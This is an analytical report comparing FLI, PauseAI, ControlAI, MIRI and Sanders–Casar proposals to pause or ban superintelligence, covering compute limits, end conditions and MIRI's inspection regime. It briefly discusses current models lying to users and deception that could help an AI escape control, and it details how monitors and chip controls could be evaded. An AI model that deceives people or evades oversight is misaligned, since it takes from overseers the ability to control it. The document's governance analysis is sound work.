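Some work in these areas would remain legal. The technical body could classify a topic as controlled, which would let researchers continue under review, or as prohibited. Member countries could not carry out prohibited research, help with it, encourage it or share its results. The draft explicitly permits work on narrow applications such as medical diagnosis, scientific discovery and industrial automation.

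ControlAI's draft bill also restricts research. It bans AI systems from directing AI research but leaves human researchers free to look for better algorithms. MIRI would restrict research based on its subject, even if one person did it by hand.

#### Objections to the research limits

The restrictions on research are probably the part of MIRI's plan that would be hardest to write into law. An inspector can add up FLOP, but people will disagree about whether a new method improves a model "significantly". A researcher may not know whether it does until after running the experiment, and by then the knowledge the restrictions were meant to prevent already exists.

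Research on safety can also make AI more capable. Researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback partly to make AI do what people want. The method trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, and it later helped turn language models into popular commercial chatbots. Under MIRI's agreement, officials would have to decide whether such a method was mainly a safety measure or a forbidden advance. They would sometimes forbid safety work by mistake, and sometimes allow advances that the agreement is meant to stop.

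MIRI's precedent is the American "born secret" doctrine from the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, under which certain information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen discovers it. The doctrine shows that a democracy can restrict research. But nuclear weapons research mostly took place in government laboratories, whereas thousands of AI researchers work in companies and universities around the world and publish openly. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement creates some risk of authoritarian abuse, but they consider it smaller than the risk on the present course.

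PauseAI is more tentative and suggests, under long-term policy, that governments consider limits on publishing new training algorithms and on improvements in hardware, including chip design, photonic chips (which compute with light) and quantum computing. The suggestion on algorithms focuses on publication, so a company could apparently still develop a better one and keep it secret. Such a limit would slow the spread of new methods but do little to stop a frontier company from using its own.

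### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The Sanders–Casar bill in the US Congress would permanently ban superintelligence, as FLI and ControlAI want, and temporarily pause the development of advanced AI, as PauseAI wants. *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* (Landes, 2026) identifies the bill as S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House, and reports that the pause covers systems trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. PauseAI proposes the same computing threshold, but the reports on the bill mention no alternative test based on parameters or an exam score.

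#### When the sponsors introduced it

The bill was introduced on 23 September 2026, although MeriTalk (2026) gives the date as 3 September. On 3 September, Sen. Bernie Sanders's office announced only "forthcoming legislation", in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. A later release from the sponsors, which Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, presents the bill as introduced on the day of the release. Global News reports that it was introduced on the Wednesday of the UN General Assembly, which was 23 September. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) supports this date, since it describes the bill as still having no number on the 23rd and mentions the earlier announcement.

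The sponsors also narrowed their definition of superintelligence. Sanders and Casar's 3 September summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered any system that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. This would have permanently banned AGI that was only as good as people. The 23 September wording, quoted in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, no longer bans a system just for matching people.

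#### The pause and the rules after it

The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was running and had set safety rules. Companies would then need the department's permission to release an advanced model. According to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026), developers would also have to obtain a federal charter and open their offices, models and employees to unrestricted inspection. Roll Call adds that they would have to submit their plans before starting development.

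Casar told reporters that the bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people, or to modify their own functions. He said it would ban recursive self-improvement too, which he called "AI building AI".

The ban on deception could be the most disruptive of these. Scher and colleagues cite evidence that current models sometimes lie to users despite developers' efforts to prevent it. If a regulator read "deceive" literally, many chatbots now on the market might be illegal. Casar clearly doesn't intend this, and told reporters, "No one is coming to take away your ChatGPT." The department would need to distinguish an occasional lie from sustained deception that could help a system escape control.

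People who break the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk explains as forced dissolution and loss of their charter. They could also have to hand over their technology for the government to destroy.

#### Who supports it

Neither of the sponsors' releases lists FLI, PauseAI, ControlAI or MIRI as a supporter. The endorsements in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, came from experts and employees of AI companies. They included Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking for himself. ControlAI reportedly advised on the bill, but there is no good evidence that it or any of the other three organizations has formally endorsed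 the final version.

Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the bill's sponsors, Sanders and Casar, for taking superintelligence seriously but told Roll Call that "a more measured approach is necessary". The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, opposes the bill outright. In *Sanders-Casar AI Ban Would Sacrifice American Innovation and Competitiveness* (2026), it argues that the bill would give China a strategic advantage without removing the underlying risks.

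ITIF's objection is stronger against the pause than against the permanent ban. The pause would immediately stop American companies from training commercially valuable models while Chinese companies carried on. The bill requires the government to seek international agreements and use export controls, but the pause would take effect before either had worked. A ban on superintelligence would do much less economic harm in the meantime, because nobody is selling superintelligence.

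Both bills were in committee in November 2026, after Democrats won control of both chambers in the midterm elections. Landes notes that the party might still not unite behind a bill with 20-year prison sentences. Unless Congress passes the bills before its term ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to introduce them again.

### Four AI projects under the different rules

The differences are easier to see with particular projects. Companies rarely publish how much computing they use, so the figures here are assumptions:

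- **A frontier model.** A company trains a new general model with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. It wants the best model on the market but doesn't claim to be building superintelligence.
- **A smaller general model.** A start-up trains a model with 120 billion parameters, using 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. It expects a score of 90% on MMLU.
- **Further training.** A company takes an existing general model, which needed 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and uses another 2 × 10²³ to make it better at programming.
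- **A protein model.** A laboratory trains a model with 10 billion parameters to predict the shapes of proteins, using 5 × 10²³ FLOP. The model can't do anything else.

| Text | Frontier model | Smaller general model | Further training | Protein model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLI's statement | No clear answer | Legal | Legal, unless the result is superintelligence | Legal |
| PauseAI's proposal | Stopped | Stopped | No clear answer | Exempt from the pause, but may need approval |
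| ControlAI's UK draft | Legal if the company takes precautions on dangerous skills | Depends on the government's rules on skills | Depends on the effect on hacking | Probably unaffected |
| MIRI's draft agreement | Prohibited | Prohibited | Prohibited | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Paused | Outside the pause | No clear answer | Outside the pause |

FLI's statement doesn't define when the development of superintelligence begins, so it is unclear whether the frontier model would be prohibited. The training run would probably be legal if nobody expected it to produce a superintelligence. Under ControlAI's draft, the company would have to prevent material improvements in skills such as independent hacking, which might be very difficult for a model meant to be the best in the world.

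PauseAI and the American bill differ most on the start-up's model. The model uses half of the 10²⁵ FLOP that would trigger either pause, but PauseAI's would still cover it because of its exam score. MIRI would prohibit it because it uses five times the computing MIRI would allow.

PauseAI's proposal leaves unclear whether its limit of 10²⁵ FLOP includes the computing already used to train a model. If it does, any further training of a model above the limit would be forbidden, and a bank could not make small adjustments to a large model it had downloaded. If only new computing counts, a company could keep improving its best model indefinitely, as long as each round of training stayed below the limit. The published descriptions of the Sanders–Casar bill leave the same question open.

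MIRI avoids most of this problem by setting a separate limit for post-training, which the company in the example exceeds by a factor of two. Inspectors would still have to add up repeated rounds of post-training, or the company could split the work into three parts and stay below the limit each time. Aguirre's counting rule, which adds fine-tuning to a model's total, would be a natural way to do this. But the company's project would be legal under his example limit of 10²⁷ FLOP.

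All the campaigns say they want to keep AI like the protein model, but PauseAI's agency might have to approve it because it has ten times the 1 billion parameters in PauseAI's example. MIRI would require approval because of the amount of computing involved. A later version with three times as much training would exceed 10²⁴ FLOP and probably need special permission, which MIRI says the technical body could grant for narrow medical purposes.

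The American bill's pause wouldn't apply to the protein model, but its ban on systems that help design biological weapons might. A model that helps chemists design a medicine could also help someone design a toxin, even if its training run was small. Before it started training, the laboratory would want to know how much help the ban allows.

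## When each restriction would end

In March 2023, FLI called for a pause of at least six months, and Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI publicly refused to sign FLI's letter because he thought that was far too little. FLI has since dropped the number. None of the four organizations now gives an end date for its restriction. Most set conditions that would be hard to meet, and for some of these it would be hard to tell whether they had been met.

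### The six-month pause of 2023

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter with 31,810 signatures, called for a pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. During the pause, companies and independent experts would write shared safety rules that outside experts would audit. If the companies didn't stop quickly, governments would impose a moratorium.

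FLI wanted the rules to make AI systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", which borrows the criminal standard of proof. But in a footnote, FLI supports this with a much weaker precedent, the OECD's principle that AI should not pose an "unreasonable safety risk". A medicine with rare but serious side effects could meet the OECD's standard but not FLI's.

The letter did not explain what should happen if the rules weren't ready after six months. In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the Future of Life Institute (FLI) admitted that the wider reforms it wanted would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months", but it hoped that a short pause would get the companies talking and build political will. It also argued that six months was too short for other countries to catch up. Fortune (2023) pointed out that FLI wanted a verifiable pause but didn't describe how to verify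 it.

Yudkowsky (2023), in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, published in TIME, wanted governments to shut down the large clusters of chips that companies use for training, and he set no date for turning them back on. He agreed that FLI's six-month pause would be better than nothing and said he respected everyone who had signed its letter, but he did not sign because he thought the letter understated the danger and was "asking for too little to solve it". FLI had written about AI that could compete with humans, whereas he was worried about what happens once AI is much smarter than they are. He wrote that people could in principle survive building such a system, but that it would take "precision and preparation and new scientific insights" (quoted in Futurism) and probably something other than today's neural networks, whose inner workings nobody can read.

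Yudkowsky knew he was asking for a lot. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, he argues that politicians would agree only if they realized that carrying on as usual would kill their own children, so campaigners should honestly tell people what it would take to prevent that. FLI had asked for something companies might conceivably accept, hoping more would follow.

The six months ended in September 2023 without a pause. Google spent part of that time training Gemini, its rival to GPT-4, and released it in December. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, launched the AI company xAI in July. According to Longterm Wiki's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, governments took up AI with new urgency while companies kept accelerating and invested heavily in infrastructure. The UK hosted an international AI safety summit that autumn, though it is hard to say how much the letter contributed.

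The letter may also have done some harm to its own cause. thezvi declined to sign it but was at first glad it existed, and he now thinks he was wrong to be glad. He says opponents have used it for years to mock anyone who worries about advanced AI, claiming that they all wanted to stop development in 2023. But Yudkowsky's much larger request got nowhere either, so it doesn't follow that FLI should have asked for more.

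### What would have to be true first

The Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement replaced the six-month period with two conditions, scientific consensus on safety and public buy-in. Both are minimum requirements, so a government could keep the prohibition even after they were met.

"Broad" presumably allows for some dissent, since FLI wrote in its 2023 FAQs that it did not think full consensus on all the difficult issues was possible. AI researchers were far from a broad consensus then. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences about what would happen if AI outperformed humans at every task. Of those who responded, 38% saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. The other 62% gave a lower figure, but someone who expects a 5% chance of extinction doesn't think the technology is safe either.

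Public buy-in is easier to measure, though FLI doesn't define "strong" or say which countries' people count. In the polling FLI published with the statement, 64% agreed with its position and 5% supported the status quo. The second condition concerns how many people would want superintelligence once scientists had declared it safe, which those figures don't measure.

FLI's wording has spread to other campaigns. In a January 2026 House of Lords debate that also covered ControlAI's campaign, Lord Clement-Jones used almost exactly the same two conditions to describe the aims of a different appeal, the Global Call for AI Red Lines.

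PauseAI's main conditions for ending the pause are that AI can be built safely and is under democratic control. The details of its proposal are stricter, because they allow training above the limits only if someone can guarantee that the system is safe. Engineers usually have to show only that the chance of failure is acceptably small. PauseAI also accepts that the alignment problem, which is how to make an AI system reliably pursue what people want, may be unsolvable, in which case it would never allow the training. The reworded proposal of February 2025 keeps the same condition for ending the pause.

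Democratic control requires more than public buy-in. If most people were happy for one trusted company to build and run a superintelligence, FLI's second condition might be met, but PauseAI would still object because it considers superintelligence too powerful for any single company or country to control.

MIRI wants a halt to last until researchers have "justified confidence" that progress can resume without catastrophic risk, which it thinks could take decades of dedicated work. They would first have to understand how AI systems work and find robust ways to steer them, and MIRI believes they can do very little of either today. Scher and colleagues suggest more specific conditions for their draft agreement, while leaving the details open to debate:

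- Alignment researchers have a record, over several years, of successfully solving problems in their field.
- Experts agree that the methods for aligning superintelligence work.
- Strong controls exist against misuse and against the spread of dangerous AI.
- A globally monitored project is ready to develop AI with due caution.

Governments might also insist on solutions to other problems, such as mass unemployment and the concentration of power.

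Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially compared with the current race, but might not be enough. Since nobody knows how hard alignment is, they would prepare for a long halt that leaders could later cut short. Some researchers hope to shorten alignment research by having AI do it. Scher and colleagues call relying on this an irresponsible gamble, because early systems might be untrustworthy or too weak to solve the problem, and more capable ones would be more dangerous to build.

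The first condition on MIRI's list has a weakness that Scher and colleagues more or less acknowledge elsewhere in the paper. They expect much harder alignment problems to appear only in systems so advanced that humanity could not recover from a failure. If so, ten years of success with weaker systems would be encouraging but could not show that the same methods would work on a superintelligence. Someone would eventually have to decide that the theory was good enough to justify the risk.

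### ControlAI's twenty years

ControlAI is the only one of the four that gives a number of years. In *A Narrow Path*, it sets out a plan in three phases:

- **Safety.** Countries immediately adopt laws and create institutions that should prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years.
- **Stability.** International institutions keep these controls from collapsing because of rivalry between countries or rogue developers.
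- **Flourishing.** Scientists learn to measure intelligence properly and to design AI that is safe from the start, as foundations for "transformative AI under human control".

ControlAI's target is for the first measures to hold for 20 years, and elsewhere it says "at least" 20. Companies wouldn't automatically be allowed to build superintelligence after that. The last phase doesn't necessarily include superintelligence, since AI could transform the economy without greatly outperforming people at everything.

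ControlAI's draft UK bill has no end date, no test for repeal, and no exception for a developer who finds a reliable way to control a superintelligence. Under clause 8, a court deciding whether a developer was reckless must not give credit for extra precautions designed to manage the risks of a superintelligence rather than prevent its development. Better safety research would therefore not make building one legal unless Parliament changed the law.

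Under the bill, an emergency order to stop work on a dangerous system would last up to six months, and the Home Secretary could renew it after reviewing the case and giving Parliament the reasons. The rules on precursors would be easier to tighten than to loosen. The Home Secretary could add new skills and research goals to the restricted lists, but removing automated AI research or any of the four original skills would take another Act, because the bill itself requires them to be listed.

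The lack of an end date is normal for a criminal law, and it matters less in a British Act than in a treaty because a later Parliament can repeal almost any Act by a simple majority. But the bill would also make the government seek a worldwide prohibition. Once the UK had joined such an agreement, repealing the Act might breach it, so the agreement's terms would matter more than the bill's.

### Who would decide

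| Text | Who decides | On what evidence | Could a minority keep the restriction in place? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLI's statement | It doesn't say | The views of scientists and the public | A large minority of scientists probably could |
| PauseAI's proposal | An international agency, for each training run | Safety research and independent tests | Depends on voting rules that PauseAI doesn't give |
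| ControlAI's UK draft | Parliament | Whatever persuades a majority | No, though the House of Lords could delay repeal |
| MIRI's draft agreement | An Executive Council, initially the US and China | The record of alignment research and expert agreement | Either country could, while the council has only two members |

FLI's conditions are the easiest to abuse because the statement doesn't specify who decides whether they have been met. A president who wanted to lift the prohibition could gather a panel of sympathetic scientists and announce a consensus. Opponents could list scientists who disagree to show that no consensus exists. Legislators who adopted FLI's wording would need to decide which experts count and how many must agree.

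Under PauseAI's proposal, the pause might not end on a single day. The agency could approve one training run, refuse the next and gradually become more permissive. One mistaken approval wouldn't release every developer from the pause at once, but a great deal would depend on the agency's staff. If companies could wear them down with repeated applications, the pause could end without anyone openly deciding to end it.

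While the United States and China were the only members of MIRI's council, it could not make a majority decision unless both agreed. Scher and colleagues expect other powerful countries to join, but they want few parties to have a say over changes so that the agreement can adapt quickly. Most countries would have to accept decisions they had no vote on. That may be realistic, but it is hard to call it democratic control in PauseAI's sense.

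A small country that left MIRI's agreement would still be constrained by it, because the coalition would aim its export controls mainly at countries outside the agreement, and members could go as far as disrupting a project that was working toward superintelligence. The US or China would be much harder to restrain. Scher and colleagues admit that the agreement may not last as long as necessary. Leaders could have to choose between staying in the agreement, at the risk that a secret project builds superintelligence, and abandoning it to take the risk of building superintelligence themselves.

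### Elmore's Pause World

Holly Elmore of PauseAI US, writing about what people would do in a "Pause World", thinks a pause would give scientists a chance to reach the kind of consensus that FLI asks for. She sees near-consensus among the people working on AI today, but distrusts it because they all work for the AI industry or depend on it. Academics can't keep up, since peer-reviewed research usually describes models at least a year old. If companies stopped releasing larger models, independent researchers could study the existing ones properly.

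This is probably the best argument that a pause could help bring about its own end. It assumes that researchers have access to the models' internals. Anyone can download open models such as gpt-oss-120B, but a pause on training would not by itself make companies share their most capable systems. A law could require them to, but that would make those systems easier to steal or misuse.

Elmore also expects a treaty to bring democratic oversight, ideally through a body such as the United Nations. She thinks even an agreement between only the US and China would represent more of the world's people than the present arrangement and reduce the pressure to build recklessly. People would still benefit from narrow AI, for example in cancer treatment, and there would be enough time for real trials.

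Much of the essay consists of questions she doesn't claim to answer. She asks whether world leaders could safely consult AI systems, how people would live if they could no longer sell their labor, and whether it is ethical to use AI that might be sentient. She also asks whether alignment is possible at all, or whether AI must stay below some limit forever, and what principle we would use to set that limit. An advocate of a pause could therefore come to support a permanent limit, depending on the research findings.

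### Would a pause become a permanent ban?

A commenter on thezvi's post doubted that any technology, from fire and the printing press to cellphones, had ever met FLI's two conditions, and saw them as an excuse to suppress AI more or less forever. Dean Ball said he would have kept quiet if FLI had written that nobody should ever build superintelligence, but the "until proven safe" part worried him. He didn't see how existing research could continue under it.

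Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed the statement, was surprised because he had assumed that FLI included the conditions as a concession to people like Ball. But Ball's point makes some sense, because a permanent ban on a distant technology can leave current work alone, while a demand for proof raises the question of which experiments are safe enough to run to produce it. PauseAI partly answers that question by saying it wants a way to approve certain training runs, in part because researchers may need to build some AI to learn how to make it safe.

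The reader's objection depends on how much certainty the conditions require. If scientists must prove that nothing will go wrong, the ban is effectively permanent. thezvi doesn't think anyone can prove a superintelligence safe, and would accept a very low but nonzero risk. None of the four groups' demands includes a figure for acceptable risk. Scher and colleagues call a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable, and note that society takes strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely. A limit based on their comparison would be below 0.1%, which is a hundredth of 10%. Researchers who could agree that the risk was below 5% might need decades more to agree that it was below 0.1%, if they ever did.

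FLI's historical examples include both temporary and lasting restrictions. Its 2023 FAQs cite the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists who had halted some experiments with recombinant DNA (DNA combined from different organisms) agreed on rules for resuming them. That pause ended fairly soon, and the field flourished. But the letter's examples of technologies that society has stopped also include human cloning and eugenics, and few people regard those as paused until scientists make them safe. At Asilomar, scientists could match riskier experiments with stricter physical containment. No one knows what containment would be adequate for a superintelligence, so a restriction on it is unlikely to end as quickly.

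Max Tegmark of FLI has defended calling for a rule before working out its details by arguing that people were right to demand a ban on child labor before defining "child" or "labor". The comparison works well as a defense of FLI's prohibition, but it is less helpful on the conditions for lifting that prohibition, since campaigners against child labor did not plan to allow it again later.

The restrictions PauseAI and MIRI propose could last a very long time, and both groups are open about this, so "pause" is an optimistic word for them. Politicians who want to schedule the end of a restriction would find the Sanders–Casar bill easier to work with, because officials could set up its new department and write the safety rules within a few years, whether or not anyone had solved alignment.

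### Preparing for the restart

A company that knows when a pause will end can have its chips, data and staff ready for that day. A six-month pause might hardly delay the company if it needed the time to prepare its next training run anyway. Nora Belrose, a critic whom PauseAI quotes, describes a more dangerous version of the problem, known as a hardware overhang. Chips keep improving during the pause, and when it ends all at once, developers can train much more powerful models more cheaply. AI might then advance faster than it would have without a pause, and people would have less time to notice something going wrong.

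Better algorithms would add to the jump. Scher and colleagues cite a rate of improvement that cuts the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year. If that rate held during a six-month pause, the same chips would be about 1.7 times (√3) as effective when training resumed. After five years, they would be 243 times (3⁵) as effective, before counting any improvement in the chips. The gain would probably be smaller, since researchers discover and test some improvements by training large models, which they couldn't do during the pause.

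PauseAI calls the risk of an overhang a serious concern but thinks there are strong arguments that one is unlikely. It says it supports a pause on relevant improvements in computing, whereas its main proposal only asks governments to consider limiting advances in hardware. It also says training should not resume, on new or old hardware, until people know how to build safe AI.

Replacing the date with a condition helps less than one might expect. All four proposals would let companies keep using their existing models, so companies would still have a commercial reason to buy chips, which they could later use for training. They would also have a new reason to influence whoever judged whether the condition had been met. A company could fund friendly research to create the appearance of scientific consensus, or advertise to win public buy-in. Elmore raises the same concern, asking how to prevent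 special interests from hijacking AI research.

MIRI's proposal protects best against a sudden restart, because its agreement would restrict research on algorithms and better chips as well as training. If development resumed only in a globally monitored project, companies would also gain little from stockpiling chips. But the agreement would let people keep using existing chips and let factories make more. Scher and colleagues concede that a country could break the agreement and move quickly, whereas if governments dismantled the chips and the supply chain, it might need a decade or more to rebuild. They accept this risk so that people can keep using today's AI.

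Kokotajlo's team has proposed a slowdown that would avoid a single restart. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, their scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, has the US and China agree to ban runaway intelligence explosions. Superintelligence then arrives in 2040, after a decade of cautious alignment work. The economy grows extremely fast in the meantime, so AI would clearly still be advancing. Inspectors would have a harder job than under MIRI's halt, because they would have to tell cautious progress from the start of a runaway process when both use large numbers of chips.

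## How the restrictions would be enforced, and which countries must act first

Of the four organizations, only MIRI has worked out in detail how countries could check that others were keeping an agreement. PauseAI lists methods that an international agency could use, FLI wants governments to develop the technology for these checks, and ControlAI's bill relies on the British authorities. ControlAI wants one country to pass a law first and then recruit others, while MIRI would start with a deal between the United States and China.

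### How MIRI's agreement would work

#### The council and the technical body

Countries that joined MIRI's agreement would form a coalition with two governing bodies. The Executive Council would set policy, adopt the budget and appoint the head of the Coalition Technical Body, whose staff would coordinate inspections and keep the records. At first only the United States and China would sit on the council, and each could veto the technical body's decisions.

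If a delay would be dangerous, the head of the technical body could act alone to lower a training limit, reduce the number of chips people may keep unmonitored or restrict another area of research. The change would take effect immediately but lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. This power would help if researchers discovered a much cheaper way to train powerful models, because governments might need months to negotiate a response.

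Taiwan would need a special arrangement. It makes most of the world's AI chips, but China claims it as Chinese territory and would object to its signing as a separate state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying what Taiwan already does for nuclear power. Taiwan doesn't belong to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty but says it follows the treaty's principles, and it lets the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect its nuclear sites under a three-way agreement with the United States.

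#### Finding and registering the chips

Inspectors can't check what chips are doing until they know where the chips are. Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each country would have to find every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s and house it in a facility open to inspection. It would give the technical body a register of the chips' locations, types, quantities and serial numbers, and update it at least every 90 days. Moving chips would require 14 days' notice and the technical body's approval. A broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors certified that it had been destroyed, since a country could otherwise report chips as broken and then secretly repair them.

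Owners could keep their chips. A large data center would usually stay where it is and get cameras and inspectors. A small company might have to move its chips into a bigger facility and use them remotely, which Scher and colleagues consider a modest burden because many companies already use cloud computing.

An appendix to the agreement sets out a timetable that starts with the largest clusters:

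| Size of cluster | Time it would need for a forbidden training run (10²⁴ FLOP) | When monitoring should begin |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100s | About 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 H100s | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 H100s | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 H100s | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 H100s | 2 years | Year 2 |

These times assume that developers use low-precision arithmetic, which runs about twice as fast on an H100 as the usual 16-bit arithmetic. For most cluster sizes, monitoring would begin around when a cluster could finish its first forbidden run. Only the very largest clusters could finish one well before then, and intelligence agencies probably already know where those are. The two years for the smallest clusters conflict with the 120 days in the main text, so negotiators would have to choose between them.

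Large data centers are hard to hide because they use so much power. An H100 chip uses about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts before any cooling, and the power lines that supply them are visible in satellite images. Inspectors might also visit aluminum smelters and desalination plants, which use similar amounts of power, to check that none are secretly housing chips. But 16 H100s use only about as much power as a home charger for an electric car. To find clusters that small, the authorities would need sales records, informants and officers posing as buyers.

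Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find clusters of 10,000 chips. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000 and expect those below 100 to be quite difficult to find. They also estimate that smugglers have already taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Even if the number were only 100,000 and inspectors found 99% of them, someone who put the remaining 1,000 in one place could complete a forbidden training run in twelve days.

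New chips would be much easier to track. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print them. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence*, a talk about an earlier draft, Scher (2025) guessed that about three factories produced all the main processors for AI chips. Inspectors could record every chip as it left the factory and follow it to a monitored data center. They would also need access to China's chip industry, which is smaller but growing. The council could limit how many chips the world makes each year, so that no country could stockpile them before leaving the agreement.

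#### Checking what the chips are doing

MIRI would let people keep running existing models, so inspectors would need to tell ordinary use from training. They could do this in several ways:

- They could slow the connections between groups of chips. In a large training run, thousands of chips constantly exchange updates to the model, whereas a finished model can answer questions on a small group of chips that hardly communicates with the others.
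- They could ask the operator for a list of the jobs its chips had run, then repeat a sample on other chips and compare the results.
- They could measure power use, heat and network traffic from outside the chips.
- Manufacturers could build controls into the chips themselves, which would report what they were doing or let the council switch them off remotely.

Controls built into the chips would be the most convenient way to enforce the restrictions, but today's chips aren't secure enough. A government that owned the chips could take them apart and disable the controls. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that secure versions would take two to five years to develop. Until then, inspectors would need to be in the data centers, and any chips they couldn't check properly would have to stay off. The IAEA already combines inspections with more than 1,400 surveillance cameras at nuclear sites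 worldwide.

A medium-sized training run would need permission. The developer would first have to let inspectors see all its code and training data, and could use only techniques from an approved list. An American and a Chinese inspector would both have to be at the site and approve the run in writing. The rule starts at runs costing about $11,000, so even a Brazilian university with a modest research grant might need both signatures. Inspectors couldn't take away data or storage devices, but they could still remember what they had read in a rival country's code.

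Military and intelligence data centers would face lighter oversight, with more automated monitoring and less access for foreign inspectors. Scher and colleagues admit that other countries may find this unfair. The lighter oversight would also give a government that wanted to cheat an obvious place to do so.

#### Keeping track of researchers

MIRI's limits on research would be harder to check, because satellites can't detect a new algorithm. Each country would create or appoint an agency to explain the rules to researchers and punish violations. The United States and China would interview people who had worked in the restricted fields, track where they went next, and place auditors in high-risk companies, much as American nuclear plants already have two resident inspectors each.

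This seems manageable for the small group at the frontier. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff and think that only hundreds of them are critical to frontier development. But about 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences, and perhaps tens of millions have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. Many researchers would also lose their jobs under the agreement. Scher and colleagues cite a precedent for helping them, a center founded in 1994 that gave Soviet nuclear scientists peaceful work so they would not sell their skills to other countries.

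Scher calls the research ban one of the plan's weak points and describes its approach to verification as trying almost everything. Interviews might well reveal a secret project with hundreds of staff, but they would be much less likely to uncover a few people trying a new approach on ordinary computers, especially if none of them had ever worked for a major AI company.

#### Inspecting a suspicious site

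The coalition would rely on each country's intelligence agencies to find secret projects. Member countries would also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families, and employers could not use confidentiality agreements to silence whistleblowers.

A country with credible evidence of a violation could request a challenge inspection, a visit to a site the host hasn't declared. The host would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours, and could receive at most 20 such visits a year unless the council changed the limit.

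The approval procedure has a serious flaw. Every member of the council must agree to a challenge inspection, so either the United States or China could block an inspection of its own secret data centers. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which was MIRI's model for these inspections, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it. MIRI could adopt the same rule, though it would make little sense until the council had more than two members.

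American and Chinese intelligence agencies would keep watching each other whatever the council decided, and the technical body would have to share everything it learned with both. Refusing an inspection would also look suspicious. But a country needs an inspection most when its intelligence is ambiguous, and a refusal would leave it uncertain.

#### Countries that refuse to join, cheat or leave

MIRI would make membership attractive by letting only members own large clusters or buy AI chips. Countries that stayed outside would face export controls, and members could impose sanctions and visa bans on any that worked toward superintelligence.

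As a last resort, members could take what the agreement calls Protective Actions, including cyberattacks, seizure of chips and airstrikes on data centers. The attacker would have to publish its reasons and the conditions under which it would stop, and it could not occupy territory or try to overthrow the government. Other members would promise not to retaliate. Members would need the council's permission to send inspectors to a data center but not to bomb it, since the council would review attacks only afterward. The rules for inspections should probably be looser than those for attacks.

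Scher and colleagues want the threat of force in the text because they think a clear warning deters better than a vague one. Their precedents include Stuxnet, a computer virus that wrecked Iranian centrifuges, and the Israeli and American airstrikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. Unlike Iran, the United States and China have nuclear weapons, so an attack on a data center in either country could start a nuclear war. This makes the threat least believable against them, although they are the two countries most capable of cheating.

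A member could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large clusters and chip-making equipment. It could still become a target if it then tried to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that such rules are hard to enforce, since North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. They suggest that the United States and China could install switches in each other's clusters to shut them down permanently, although the draft doesn't require this.

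#### Would it work?

Scher and colleagues believe the agreement would be technically sufficient to prevent superintelligence if countries adopted it today. They warn that better AI or new ways of developing it could make the agreement less effective, and that governments don't yet have the political will to adopt it. They made the same claims in the version they published in July 2026.

The word "today" matters in that claim. Inspectors would mainly look for training because, as of August 2025, Scher and colleagues didn't think existing models could contribute much to AI research just by running. Scher warned that inspectors' work would change greatly once AI systems did most of the research. Inspectors would then have to find out what people were using finished models for, which is much harder than detecting a training run. By September 2026, FLI was asking for immediate limits on recursive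 self-improvement, so MIRI's assumption already looked less reliable.

More chips in more places would also make the agreement harder to enforce, so Scher and colleagues expect the coalition's task to be easier the sooner it starts. But they also describe building up to the agreement in stages. The United States and China would begin with a joint declaration that included a promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure. They would then exchange confidential reports about their most important AI systems and announce major training runs in advance. Finally, they would test the inspection methods together and negotiate the full agreement.

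Countries have reached arms control agreements in a similar way, but each step would give a government more time to hide chips. In his talk, Scher imagined a country that knew inspectors were coming in a year and built a secret data center before they arrived.

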